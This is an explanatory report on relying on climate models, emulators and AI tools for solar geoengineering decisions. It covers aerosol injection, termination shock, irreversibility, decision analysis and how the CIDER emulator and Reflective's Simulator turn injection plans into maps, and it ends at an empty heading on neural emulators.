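# Relying on AI models for irreversible planetary decisions such as solar geoengineering

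## Solar geoengineering, climate models and emulators

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), is the deliberate reflection of more sunlight into space to cool the Earth. It would not remove carbon dioxide from the air or stop the gas from acidifying the oceans, so most researchers who take it seriously discuss it as a supplement to cutting emissions. Their interest has grown as the cuts have fallen behind. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing for policymakers from the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, reports that the average surface temperature in 2015–2024 was about 1.24 °C above its pre-industrial level, and cites a United Nations estimate that current policies lead to warming peaking at about 3.1 °C this century.

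Nobody has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate. Scientists have learned about its effects mainly from computer models, and to a lesser extent from volcanic eruptions. The models are slow and need a lot of computing power, so researchers have begun to replace some of the runs with emulators, which approximate a model's results in seconds.

### How aerosol injection would cool the Earth

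Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the most researched method of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and closer to 20 km up in the tropics. Over the following weeks, the gas would turn into sulphuric acid, which would condense with water into droplets smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Droplets of that size scatter sunlight efficiently, and some of the scattered light would go back to space, slightly cooling the surface below.

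The method depends on releasing the sulphur at high altitude. Rain washes sulphate out of the lower atmosphere within days, but it does not rain in the stratosphere, so the droplets stay up for a year or so. A slow circulation carries them from the tropics towards the poles, where they sink and fall out. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) models the haze as building up over four months, drifting between belts of latitude with the seasons and then decaying exponentially. Nearly all of one year's sulphur is gone within a year or two. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling. Abruptly stopping a large programme would cause a burst of rapid warming called termination shock.

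Scientists compare the warming from greenhouse gases with the cooling from solar geoengineering in terms of forcing, which is an outside influence on the climate's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Royal Society puts the forcing from the carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times at about 2.3 watts per square metre. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at an average of about 340 watts per square metre, and clouds, gases, particles and the ground already reflect some 30% of it. Cancelling the carbon dioxide forcing would mean reflecting roughly another 0.7% of the incoming light. The two would cancel only on average, because carbon dioxide traps heat day and night in every season, while a reflective haze works only where the sun is shining. One consequence is that global rainfall would fall by more than it would if the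 same cooling came from lower greenhouse gas concentrations.

Solar geoengineering is usually compared with the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which put between 10.4 and 15.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the air, according to *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*, a report on a security exercise (Sikorsky, Greensfelder and Lyons, 2026). The eruption caused 0.2–0.6 °C of cooling in the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, an introduction for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (Poulin, 2026). *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator built from climate simulations that inject 12 million tonnes every year and cool the planet by roughly one degree. One degree of cooling would therefore take roughly one Pinatubo-sized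 injection every year, indefinitely. The eruption cooled the planet by less because its haze cleared before the oceans, which respond slowly, had time to cool fully.

Pinatubo is a weaker guide to what happens after several years of injection. New sulphur would then enter air that already held droplets, and much of it would condense onto them. The larger droplets would reflect less light per tonne and fall out sooner. In Farley and colleagues' emulator, each extra tonne of sulphur dioxide therefore adds a little less aerosol optical depth (AOD), the standard measure of how much sunlight a layer of particles scatters or absorbs. A single eruption cannot show how strong that effect becomes after thirty years of injection.

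### Why there are so many possible plans

Whoever ran such a programme would have to choose where to inject, how much, and when to start, increase and stop. Models show that injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could cause large changes in tropical rainfall, because the tropical rain belt tends to shift towards the warmer hemisphere. Many studies therefore spread the sulphur evenly. For example, *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains* (2026) examines how plants would be affected by a plan that injects equal amounts at 30° north and 30° south, adjusted to hold warming at 1.5 °C while emissions follow a moderate path.

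Farley and colleagues work with seven injection latitudes, which are enough to capture the range of climate responses in the model they mainly use. If a planner chose from just five possible amounts at each latitude and revised the choices once a decade for sixty years, there would be more than 10²⁹ possible programmes. That count leaves out different emissions pathways and the possibility of several countries injecting at once without agreeing on a goal. Most of these programmes would make no sense, and many of the rest are nearly identical, but the sensible and clearly different ones still far outnumber what researchers could simulate in full.

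### Earth system models and their cost

The full simulation is an Earth system model (ESM), a physics-based representation of the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land that runs on a supercomputer. The model divides the air into boxes, computes how wind, heat, moisture and radiation change in each box over a short interval, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the decades being studied. CESM2-WACCM6, from the United States, appears often in this field. Its grid has 192 steps of latitude and 288 of longitude, and the version that Farley and colleagues describe has 79 layers, which makes more than four million boxes for the atmosphere alone. Each box is about 100 km across. Clouds and droplets are much smaller than that, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, and much of the disagreement between models comes from these formulas.

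A full run can take weeks of supercomputer time, according to *The Simulator*, the guide to a web tool from Reflective, a San Francisco organisation that supports research on aerosol injection. *A computationally efficient method to model Stratospheric Aerosol Injection experiments* (de Jong, Pflüger and colleagues, 2025) explains that injection runs need more computing than ordinary climate runs because stratospheric chemistry matters so much to the result. One run is seldom enough, because the climate also fluctuates by itself, through events such as El Niño. This internal variability can hide the forced response, which is the part of a change that a forcing causes. In the model that Farley and colleagues use, internal variability makes global temperature vary from year to year by about 0.12 °C (one standard deviation). Researchers therefore repeat the simulation from slightly different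 starting conditions and average the results. Averaging three runs, a common number, reduces the variability in a single year's average to about 0.07 °C. The variability is larger for a region than for the globe, and larger still, relative to the forced response, for rainfall.

Few injection simulations exist, and Poulin describes the main sets. Since 2011, several modelling groups have run the same idealised experiments for the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP). GLENS, a 2017 project, assumed high emissions and held temperatures at their 2020 level. ARISE-SAI followed in 2022 with moderate emissions and a target of 1.5 °C. Few climate models have been used in these projects. Some would first need a good deal of work, because they do not simulate aerosols interactively or do not represent the stratosphere properly. Reflective has proposed adding up to ten more models to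 GeoMIP, each running one subtropical and one high-latitude plan. This would make it much easier to compare models but would add little coverage of the range of possible plans.

### What an emulator is

An emulator is a fast model fitted to reproduce chosen outputs of a slower one. Its builders fit a much simpler set of equations to existing simulations, then use those equations to estimate what the slow model would produce under a plan that nobody has simulated. Farley and colleagues' emulator, CIDER, makes these estimates on a laptop in a few seconds or less. It produces maps of temperature, rainfall and evaporation, and an estimate of September sea ice in the Arctic.

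Emulators are fast because they leave things out. CIDER has no seasons, and it computes only the forced response, so users who want realistic year-to-year variability have to add it separately. Its developers say it is no substitute for an ESM and should not be used for detailed impact studies. An emulator also reproduces the errors of the model it copies. If the ESM simulates too much rain over the Sahel, so will the emulator.

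### Three ways AI enters

Emulators are the most visible use of AI in this field, but not all of them use machine learning. *Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for Scenario Space Exploration* (2025), by Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, states on a slide that CIDER does not. Its equations are few enough for a person to inspect one by one. Yet the emulator page of Reflective's research roadmap defines emulators as machine learning models and lists CIDER as an example. A map of future rainfall attributed to "AI" may therefore come from a small set of equations.

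Neural emulators, in which a neural network learns the mapping from the simulations, are at an earlier stage for aerosol injection. The University of Chicago's *AI Emulator for Climate Engineering* describes a project with Argonne National Laboratory to train one on E3SM, an American ESM, mainly to study weather extremes. *AIDE-SAI* (2026), a plan that researchers at Reflective and several American universities presented in February, proposes an emulator that would link processes from the single aircraft plume up to the whole atmosphere. Training data are the main constraint. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a collection of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first machine-learning dataset to include injection runs. The dataset needed aerosol optical depth as an additional input, because the four inputs in the earlier standard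 set did not represent stratospheric aerosols, and a network trained on those four alone could not have distinguished a world with injection from one without it.

Search software, by contrast, looks for the plan that best meets a stated goal. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) optimises the mix of latitudes and amounts and compares the results in an American and a British model. Many simulations also use a feedback controller, an algorithm that resets the injection each year according to how far the climate has strayed from its targets. These methods are mostly older mathematical optimisation rather than AI in the current popular sense, but they leave part of the choice to software, and an emulator that needs little computing power makes it possible to search through far more plans.

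An adviser could also ask a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT to summarise what is known about monsoon rainfall under injection, or to write and run the code that analyses a set of simulations. Such an assistant is not a climate model, and it would make different kinds of errors, such as misreporting a finding or analysing the wrong variable. These errors might also be harder to notice, because a climatologist will often spot an odd-looking map, but one wrong number doesn't make a fluent paragraph look unusual.

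### Who uses emulators now

At the end of 2026, the emulators' users are mostly researchers, teachers and workshop organisers. Reflective's Simulator, a public website that uses the same family of methods as CIDER, is meant for researchers, policymakers and the general public. Its guide presents the results as a way to understand trade-offs, "not as a prediction". *Reflective at the 2025 Degrees Global Forum* (Akherati, 2025) describes five teams at the Cape Town conference, each representing a continent, competing to design a deployment with the Simulator that would earn the most points for building consensus.

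In a security exercise described by Sikorsky and colleagues, more than 25 foreign-policy and security experts considered a fictional proposal, led by Canada and the United Kingdom, to inject 3 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at 60° north from 2035, rising to 14 million tonnes worldwide by 2100. The exercise used the Simulator to show local effects, including a map on which West Africa could end up with less water under the plan than without it. The organisers concluded that geopolitics, rather than scientific arguments alone, would drive countries' first reactions. The exercise was only a game, and no team played the United States, but it means that the sort of people who advise governments have already seen emulator maps.

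Emulators help researchers decide which simulations are worth running on a supercomputer. Farley and colleagues used CIDER to set the injection amounts for a scenario in which three parties inject without coordinating, before running it in the full model. Researchers also use neural networks to add local detail to coarse simulations. According to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a preprint by Dong, Hurrell and Barnes used a neural network to estimate extreme rainfall across the contiguous United States and found that injection could nearly halve the projected increase.

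No government has announced a decision to deploy solar geoengineering, so none is on record as having based one on an emulator, though any private use by officials would not show in the public record. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, wrote on 3 December 2026 that the world had not decided whether to use the technology. A D. Kushnir also co-authored a preprint from Stardust, a company developing particles for injection, so this source may not be disinterested, though the claim is hardly controversial. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a planning tool for European policymakers, sets its imagined decisions in 2036. Lazard (2026) sees less time, describing in *Planetary Power* how states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while governance lags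 behind.

If a government relied on an emulator, its decision would depend on a series of earlier steps. Modellers choose an emissions pathway and run an Earth system model, and someone fits an emulator to the output. A planner or a search algorithm uses the emulator to pick latitudes, amounts and dates. Advisers turn the maps into a recommendation, perhaps with a language model's help, and ministers accept or reject it. Errors pass easily from one step to the next. The emulator inherits a rainfall bias in the original model, the search may then settle on a plan that looks good only because of that bias, and the map that reaches a minister doesn't show where the error began. Once a large programme had been running for some decades, a minister who stopped believing the map could not safely end it at once.

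## What a deployment could not undo

Aerosol injection is easy to reverse in the narrow sense that the haze it produces is temporary. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses a decay time of about one year, based on observations of volcanic eruptions. At that rate, if the aircraft stopped flying, 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, a little under half after nine months and about 5% after three years.

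Restoring the earlier climate would be much harder. A sudden stop could itself cause damage, and some effects would outlast the particles. Governments that wanted to stop might also lack the power to do so.

### Warming after a sudden stop

Carbon dioxide would keep building up in the atmosphere for as long as emissions continued. In *The Geoengineering Put*, an economic model of solar geoengineering, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) call the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature the world would have without the haze "ecological debt". Termination shock happens when the haze is lost and the temperature quickly rises by the full size of that gap.

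*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models that had run the same idealised experiment. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and the modellers offset the warming by dimming the Sun. After 50 years they restored the sunlight all at once and ran the models for 20 more years. Just before the stop, the planet was on average 0.12 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, against 1.33 °C in runs without the dimming. Most of that difference disappeared within a decade. In that decade the planet warmed about four times faster than under rising carbon dioxide alone (2.4 to 7 times in individual models), and global rainfall rose almost seven times faster. Land and high latitudes warmed fastest across the models, but the pattern of rainfall change varied much more from model to model. The droplets used in a real deployment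 would take months to clear, so the experiment exaggerates how abruptly the warming would begin.

*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) simulated a harsher case in a single American climate model. Aerosol injection began in 2035, grew enough to cancel all further warming and ended abruptly in 2060. Over the next 20 years the planet warmed by 1.16 °C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975. Over the first five years, summers on land warmed at a rate of 3.3 °C per decade. These figures come from only two runs on a very high emissions path, which leads to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100. But in tests with other emissions paths and stopping dates, the level of greenhouse gases mainly determined how fast the warming came. Cutting emissions during a programme would therefore make a sudden stop less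 dangerous.

The speed of warming after an abrupt stop matters most for species that have to move to stay in a suitable climate. SRM360's *What is termination shock*, a guide for general readers, cites a study in which such a stop would force species to migrate almost three times faster, on average, than under moderate warming.

Real interruptions might be brief or partial. *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* simulated an abrupt end, a ten-year phase-out, and gaps of one and two years, then used the runs to train an emulator that estimates global temperature for other kinds of interruption. In another simulated scenario, only one of three parties stops injecting.

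### Backup aircraft and slow exits

Parker and Irvine criticise most studies for simulating the worst case without asking how likely it is. They argue that termination shock requires a programme that is masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly and stays off for many months. They propose a limit of 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade. About half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years of a stop, so a programme providing up to roughly 0.4 °C of cooling could end overnight without exceeding that limit. A larger programme would have to be phased out over 50 years for each degree of cooling.

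Because the haze and the oceans both respond slowly, somebody would also have some months to restart the flights before temperatures rose much. Parker and Irvine suggest spreading the aircraft over many sites and keeping spares. They assume the equipment would initially cost about $50 billion, and calculate that global output would have to fall by more than 90% before that sum exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Parker and Irvine expect countries to protect such a system as they protect nuclear power stations, though they admit that precautions have failed before, as at Fukushima and in New Orleans.

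In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist McKinnon argues that these expectations are far too hopeful. Dispersal would not help much if one country made the aircraft, another the nozzles and a third the sulphur compounds, because losing any one of them could ground the whole fleet. Backup fleets could even increase the danger, because whoever controlled the only working fleet would have enormous power, and the owner of a spare one would therefore have a reason to sabotage the others. McKinnon also points out that governments could have afforded to cut emissions decades ago and mostly did not, which suggests that governments able to afford a restart might still not order one.

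McKinnon does not dispute the grace period of months, which is probably long enough to deal with a cyberattack or a local disaster. A war or a long diplomatic quarrel could easily outlast it, and there is no record from which to estimate how often that would happen. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance of termination each year, or about 22% over 50 years, and that nobody ever restarts.

A gradual phase-out avoids the shock but not the warming. At Parker and Irvine's pace, ending 2 °C of cooling would take a century and leave the world 2 °C hotter than when the phase-out began, plus any warming from new emissions. Ending a programme without that warming requires removing carbon dioxide. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, put the capacity of engineered removal at about 100,000 tonnes a year, against emissions of roughly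 40 billion. Hartzmark and Shue imagine a breakthrough that raises capacity to 15 billion tonnes a year, enough to lower the atmospheric concentration by 1.92 parts per million annually. Even with no new emissions, it would take about 46 years at that rate to get from 600 parts per million to the 512 at which injection starts in their model.

### Effects that would outlast the particles

Ozone falls somewhat in all five models in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) during the first three decades of a programme that starts in 2025 and offsets later warming under moderate emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme's effects panel warns in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation* that such losses could alter rainfall and the ultraviolet light reaching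 the ground. That warning is about a strong programme that has to keep growing because emissions stay high. Much of the ozone would return after the particles had gone, but skin cancers caused by the extra ultraviolet light would remain, and a species that died out after its rainfall changed would not come back.

A deployment might also affect the climate long after it ends, in ways that depend on the latitude of injection. *Legacy of stratospheric aerosol injection for limiting global warming* (Tjiputra, Olivié and colleagues, 2026) simulated injection in the tropics and in the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. All three programmes could prevent a temporary overshoot in global temperature, but they had different effects on the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards. These differences continued to influence temperatures in the far north for centuries after injection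 ended, with consequences for sea ice and permafrost. The size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from one model and a conference abstract.

### Who could end a programme

Parker and Irvine conclude that no country could end a programme alone if several others were able to continue it. That makes termination shock less likely, but a country harmed by the programme might have no way to escape it. They acknowledge that this could be worst for poor countries with little political influence. The Carnegie Endowment, an international-affairs think tank, warns that solar geoengineering could commit people to managing the climate for centuries.

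A working programme could also lose support because it appeared to have failed. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* notes that people judge the climate by what happens where they live, and that natural fluctuations could keep a region warming for years while the global average held steady. A government under pressure after a run of hot summers might then demand an end to the programme.

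Some of the commitment could begin before deployment. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the expectation of geoengineering raises the present value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the optimal carbon tax by about 3.4%. Emissions would then rise, leaving more warming for geoengineering to mask. The evidence on how people respond is mixed. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, report that many studies find no weakening of efforts to cut emissions, and some find the opposite.

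### Warming has points of no return too

Deciding not to deploy can also have irreversible consequences. The Carnegie Endowment, which is very critical of geoengineering, says that warming beyond 1.5 °C carries a substantial risk of large and irreversible changes. A collapsed ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow, and nobody could put the carbon from thawed permafrost back in the ground. Wiener and colleagues suggest that injection might help avoid such tipping points because it would act faster than emissions cuts.

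The loss from waiting depends on how long the delay lasts and what happens during it. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, simulated a start in 2045 instead of 2035. A later programme with the same temperature target has to counter an extra decade of heat in the oceans, and it cannot undo any threshold crossed in that decade.

Hartzmark and Shue favour deployment despite the risk of termination. In their main calculation, people are better off with geoengineering than without it, and the best of the starting rules they compare is to begin at once and prevent all further warming. The ranking can reverse if termination is very likely and would cause heavy losses even at moderate carbon dioxide levels. As they acknowledge, the model counts the damage from stopping but leaves out side effects while the programme runs. This omission matters because a programme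 harmful enough for governments to shut down would probably have been doing harm for some time.

### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have a standard argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in 1974 for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A developer who waits can still build next year but cannot restore the land after building on it. If better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

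Suppose, using invented figures in arbitrary units, that injection has a 70% chance of turning out well, with a gain of 50, and a 30% chance of turning out badly, with a loss of 100. Never deploying scores 0. Waiting means a loss of 10 from the warming in the meantime, but it produces evidence about which outcome to expect. The government then deploys only if the evidence favours it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
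|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way out | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 | 5 |
| Deploy now, with a way out at a loss of 20 | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 | 29 |
| Wait for evidence that is always right | 0.7 × 50 − 10 | 25 |
| Wait for evidence that is right 80% of the time | 0.56 × 50 − 0.06 × 100 − 10 | 12 |
| Wait for evidence that is right 60% of the time | 0.42 × 50 − 0.12 × 100 − 10 | −1 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 5 − 10 | −5 |

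Deploying now has a positive expected value, so a government that ignored the chance to learn would go ahead. Waiting for perfect evidence is worth five times as much because it avoids the disaster. But deploying now beats waiting if the government can end a bad programme at a loss of less than about 33. Much of the disagreement between Parker and Irvine on one side and McKinnon on the other is, in effect, about whether the real loss would be closer to 20 or to 100.

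Warming could also pass points of no return, which is a reason not to wait. If delay brought an added 10% chance of losing 250 by crossing a threshold, and early injection would have prevented that loss, the expected value of waiting for perfect evidence would fall from 25 to 0. Deploying now would then be the better choice even with no way to stop. Irreversibility therefore does not automatically favour waiting. A government has to compare what it could not undo after injection with what it could not undo after further warming, and the probabilities are very uncertain for both.

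### Evidence worth waiting for

The last rows of the table show how much the argument depends on the quality of the evidence. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the probability that the programme is good and is cleared is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the probability that it is bad and is wrongly cleared is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Waiting is still worthwhile at 80% but not at 60%, and the break-even point is about 69%. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision and would improve it often enough to outweigh the losses from delay.

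More emulator runs could meet that standard when the doubt is about the plan. Suppose ministers have seen results for one mix of injection latitudes and fear that it would dry out a particular region. An emulator could compare thousands of other mixes in an afternoon and might find one that does better in the full model. The delay would do almost no harm.

An emulator reproduces the errors of the climate model it was trained on, so running it more times would not show whether real rainfall responds as that model predicts. Simulations from independently built models could give ministers more information on this, as could good measurements of the next large volcanic eruption.

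Small outdoor experiments can test how particles form and whether they are toxic. But these experiments are too small to affect the climate, so they cannot show how it would respond, as Waxman and colleagues accept. The researchers, who work for Stardust and so have a commercial interest in how strict the rules are, propose that any system should be able to start and stop gradually, with operators measuring the change in sunlight and adjusting it within about a month.

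Parker and Irvine argue that researchers could study a global programme that cooled the climate by a few tenths of a degree, knowing that they could switch it off. But a programme small enough to stop safely would also be hard to learn from. Several years of data might be enough to show whether it had produced 0.3 °C of global cooling. Regional effects would take longer to detect, and Waxman and colleagues cite analyses in which natural fluctuations hide them for years or even decades. A government might therefore have to decide whether to expand or end the programme before it knew how the programme was affecting its own rainfall.

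## How an emulator turns an injection plan into a climate map

A government that could not yet measure how injection was affecting its rainfall would have to rely on computed maps. An injection plan is a short list of how much sulphur dioxide aircraft release, at which latitudes and in which years. CIDER, the emulator that Farley and colleagues published in March 2026, combines that list with a pathway for greenhouse gases to produce a map. It first estimates how much haze the sulphur would create, then how much the haze and the greenhouse gases would each change the global average temperature. It spreads each of those changes over the globe using a fixed pattern and adds the results together.

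Each step is simple enough to do with a calculator. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, not CIDER's fitted values.

### From sulphur to haze

Suppose aircraft release a single pulse of sulphur dioxide at one latitude. CIDER estimates how much each million tonnes still adds to the global average aerosol optical depth (AOD) *t* months later as

g(t) = β · e^(−(α + γq)t)

where *q* is the injection rate in millions of tonnes a month. The number β sets how much haze a million tonnes makes, α sets how quickly the haze clears, and γ makes it clear faster when the injection rate is higher. Each injection latitude has its own three numbers.

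The total AOD at any moment is whatever remains of all the earlier pulses. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a convolution:

AOD(t) = g(1)·q(t−1) + g(2)·q(t−2) + … + g(t)·q(0)

If β = 0.018, α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02 per month, and aircraft release a steady 1 million tonnes a month, the exponent is −0.12 times the number of months since each release. That rate is 12 million tonnes a year, as in most of the simulations behind CIDER. One month's sulphur contributes an AOD of 0.0160 after one month, 0.0088 after six months and 0.0043 after a year. With a new pulse every month, the total climbs to 0.108 after one year and 0.133 after two, then levels off near 0.141, where each month's new haze replaces what has cleared. For steady injection, the plateau is qβ / (e^(α + γq) − 1).

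If the aircraft release 2 million tonnes a month, the AOD plateaus at about 0.240. This is 1.7 times the original plateau rather than twice, because 13% of the haze clears each month instead of 11%. Doubling the original AOD would take about 2.56 million tonnes a month.

CIDER's formula uses γ to represent every effect of larger droplets, including their weaker reflection of light, as a shorter lifetime. This is a fit that works only within a certain range. With the illustrative numbers, the plateau would peak at an injection rate of around 19 million tonnes a month and fall at higher rates, which is an artefact of the formula. Nobody proposes injecting anything like that amount, and one line of algebra shows where the formula breaks down.

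### From haze to global temperature

The ocean delays the response to any forcing. CIDER represents the delay by treating the Earth's surface as the top of a bottomless slab into which heat slowly diffuses, an approximation that climate scientists have used since the 1980s. The temperature change that one brief pulse of forcing still causes after *t* months is

h(t) = μ · [1/√(πt/τ) − e^(t/τ) · erfc(√(t/τ))]

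where μ sets the size of the response, τ sets its pace, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. CIDER uses another convolution to add up the effects of all the earlier months.

The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off very slowly. If a constant haze appeared suddenly and τ were 3 years, the planet would reach 57% of its eventual cooling after 3 years, 74% after 12 years and 82% after 27. A simple exponential approach with the same τ would be 98% complete after 12 years. The slow response matters to a decision-maker because the temperature in the tenth year of a programme still depends on what the aircraft injected in the first.

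This step is linear, so doubling the AOD always doubles the cooling. If each unit of AOD eventually cooled the planet by 7 °C (again an illustrative figure), the two plateaus above would cool it by about 1.0 °C and 1.7 °C. CIDER repeats the calculation for the haze from each latitude and once for all other human forcing, which is mostly greenhouse gases. It does the same for rainfall and evaporation, with different values of μ and τ.

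Farley and colleagues found the numbers by fitting CIDER to simulations from an Earth system model, minimizing the squared differences between the two. For each latitude they used a 35-year run in which injection starts suddenly and continues at a constant 12 million tonnes a year. A constant rate gives no information about γ, so they also used runs in which the injection grows over time at matching latitudes in both hemispheres. CIDER's temperature calculation has 37 fitted numbers, five for each of the seven latitudes and two for the other forcing. It also has one map for each of these eight influences.

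### From a global average to a map

Pattern scaling turns the global figures into regional ones. It assumes that the ratio of a region's change to the global change stays the same over time. If a certain kind of injection cools the Arctic by 2 °C for every degree of global cooling, the Arctic cools by 1 °C when the globe cools by half a degree. Farley and colleagues obtained each injection pattern by averaging the last 20 years of the corresponding 35-year run.

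The table gives an invented example with two regions. Greenhouse gases have warmed the planet by 2 °C, and injections at 30° north and 30° south have together cooled it by 1 °C. Each pattern value is the local change per degree of global change.

| Influence | Global change | Pattern, region A | Change in A | Pattern, region B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | +2.0 °C | 1.5 | +3.00 °C | 0.8 | +1.60 °C |
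| Injection at 30° N | −0.6 °C | 1.8 | −1.08 °C | 0.5 | −0.30 °C |
| Injection at 30° S | −0.4 °C | 0.9 | −0.36 °C | 1.3 | −0.52 °C |
| Total | +1.0 °C | | +1.56 °C | | +0.78 °C |

Moving some of the sulphur from south to north would cool region A further and leave region B warmer, without changing the global average. CIDER does this sum for each of the roughly 55,000 squares on its map. This takes fewer than half a million multiplications, so a laptop can do it almost instantly.

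The method assumes that the patterns do not change with time or with the size of the programme, and that the effects of injecting at different latitudes simply add up. Scientists had tested both assumptions before, the first mainly for greenhouse gases, but Farley and colleagues were the first to combine them. Both would fail for a variable with hard limits, such as sea ice, which can only cover between 0% and 100% of a grid square. CIDER therefore estimates September Arctic sea ice from the region's average temperature that year, using a separate S-shaped curve for each square. The curves usually come within 5 percentage points of the full model's ice cover. They are least reliable in places that stayed frozen, or stayed open, in almost all the training simulations, because those places provide few examples of the transition.

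### How closely CIDER matches the full models

Farley and colleagues tested CIDER on simulations they had left out of the fitting. In these runs, a feedback controller spread the sulphur over four latitudes to manage the global temperature and the temperature contrasts between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. When the target was 1.0 °C above pre-industrial levels, CIDER's global temperature differed from the full model's by 0.075 °C (root mean square). Most of this mismatch could be natural fluctuation, which CIDER is not supposed to reproduce, since the full model's year-to-year variability is 0.12 °C, or about 0.07 °C in an average of three runs.

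The errors were larger for other targets. CIDER underestimated the cooling by 13% when the target was 1.5 °C, which needs less injection, and overestimated it by 8% when the target was 0.5 °C, which needs more. Such errors are expected from fitting a straight line to a curve. The line matches the full model at roughly one degree of cooling, the amount in the training runs, but gives slightly too little cooling for small programmes and slightly too much for large ones. A planner who used CIDER to choose an amount would therefore inject slightly too much in a small programme and too little in a large one.

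Because CIDER is built from separate parts, its developers could work out where this error comes from. An earlier version with a different aerosol formula matched the AOD very well for all three targets but had the same problem with temperature, so better aerosol physics alone would not fix it.

The most obvious mismatch on the map is in the North Atlantic. The training runs injected at full strength from the first year, and the sudden cooling affected the Atlantic overturning circulation faster than a gradual programme would. The fixed patterns include that effect, so CIDER applies it to gradual programmes too. Farley and colleagues think this is also why CIDER makes the northern hemisphere slightly too warm compared with the southern. This error complicates planning because the temperature difference between the hemispheres influences where the tropical rain belt sits.

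For the 1.0 °C run, a much cruder method, scaling the cooling pattern from the simulation with the 1.5 °C target, did about as well. CIDER is more useful for plans that do not resemble any existing simulation, and Farley and colleagues designed a deliberately messy one to test this. One actor begins injecting at 60° north to cool the Arctic. A second actor later injects at the equator to lower the global temperature, and a third injects in the southern hemisphere to keep the rain belt in place. In 2053 the second actor stops for good. After a year's delay, the first restarts half of its old capacity, then builds up injection at 30° north, matching the third actor's injection at 30° south by 2065.

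CIDER closely matched the full model on global AOD, global rainfall, and global and Arctic temperature, including the temperature jump after 2053. It also reproduced changes in the contrast between hemispheres, but with the same warm-north bias. This is good evidence that CIDER can handle changes in timing and latitude that were not in its training runs. It is weaker evidence that CIDER can predict rainfall in a particular country, because the comparison used averages over the globe and large regions.

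Farley and colleagues also fitted CIDER to UKESM1, a British Earth system model. The temperature and rainfall in the test run matched well, but only because two errors cancelled. CIDER overestimated the AOD and underestimated how strongly the climate responds to it. These errors would not be visible in the final temperature graph alone, and they might not cancel for a larger programme or a later decade.

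### The public version

Reflective's Simulator lets people use this approach without writing code. It combines a simple emulator of global temperature with regional patterns from full climate models, according to *About the Simulator*. The global part resembles FaIR, a widely used simple climate model. In the normal mode, a user chooses an emissions pathway, a temperature target and a start date, and the software calculates how much to inject at four latitudes. It also estimates the cost and the number of aircraft, though Reflective warns that engineers have done very little work on either. The software also shows a message if the plan would cool the planet faster than it is now warming.

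*v1.2 Update* (DeWald, 2025) describes a mode that instead lets users set the amount injected at each of seven latitudes in each decade, as they can in CIDER itself. They can then map a lopsided programme that the normal mode would never produce, such as one country injecting only in the north.

The guide attributes the Simulator's speed to thousands of climate simulations that other people have already run. The patterns do come from those simulations, but a user could easily conclude that somebody had simulated the plan on the screen. Usually the software has instead scaled and added patterns from other plans. Reflective's *SAI Simulator v1.3 Update* announced that users could download the results for other research. This makes the method's limits more important, because a crop researcher with only the downloaded file may never have read the developers' advice against using CIDER for detailed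 impact studies.

The teams behind these tools overlap. *The Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (SAI) Simulator* (Beall, Irvin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the public tool. Daniele Visioni of Cornell University co-wrote that preprint, the CIDER paper and the paper on the largest neural emulator to include injection. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field and probably improves the work. But agreement between the three tools is less reassuring than it would be if separate teams had built them from separate simulations.

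### Neural emulators that go straight from forcing to climate

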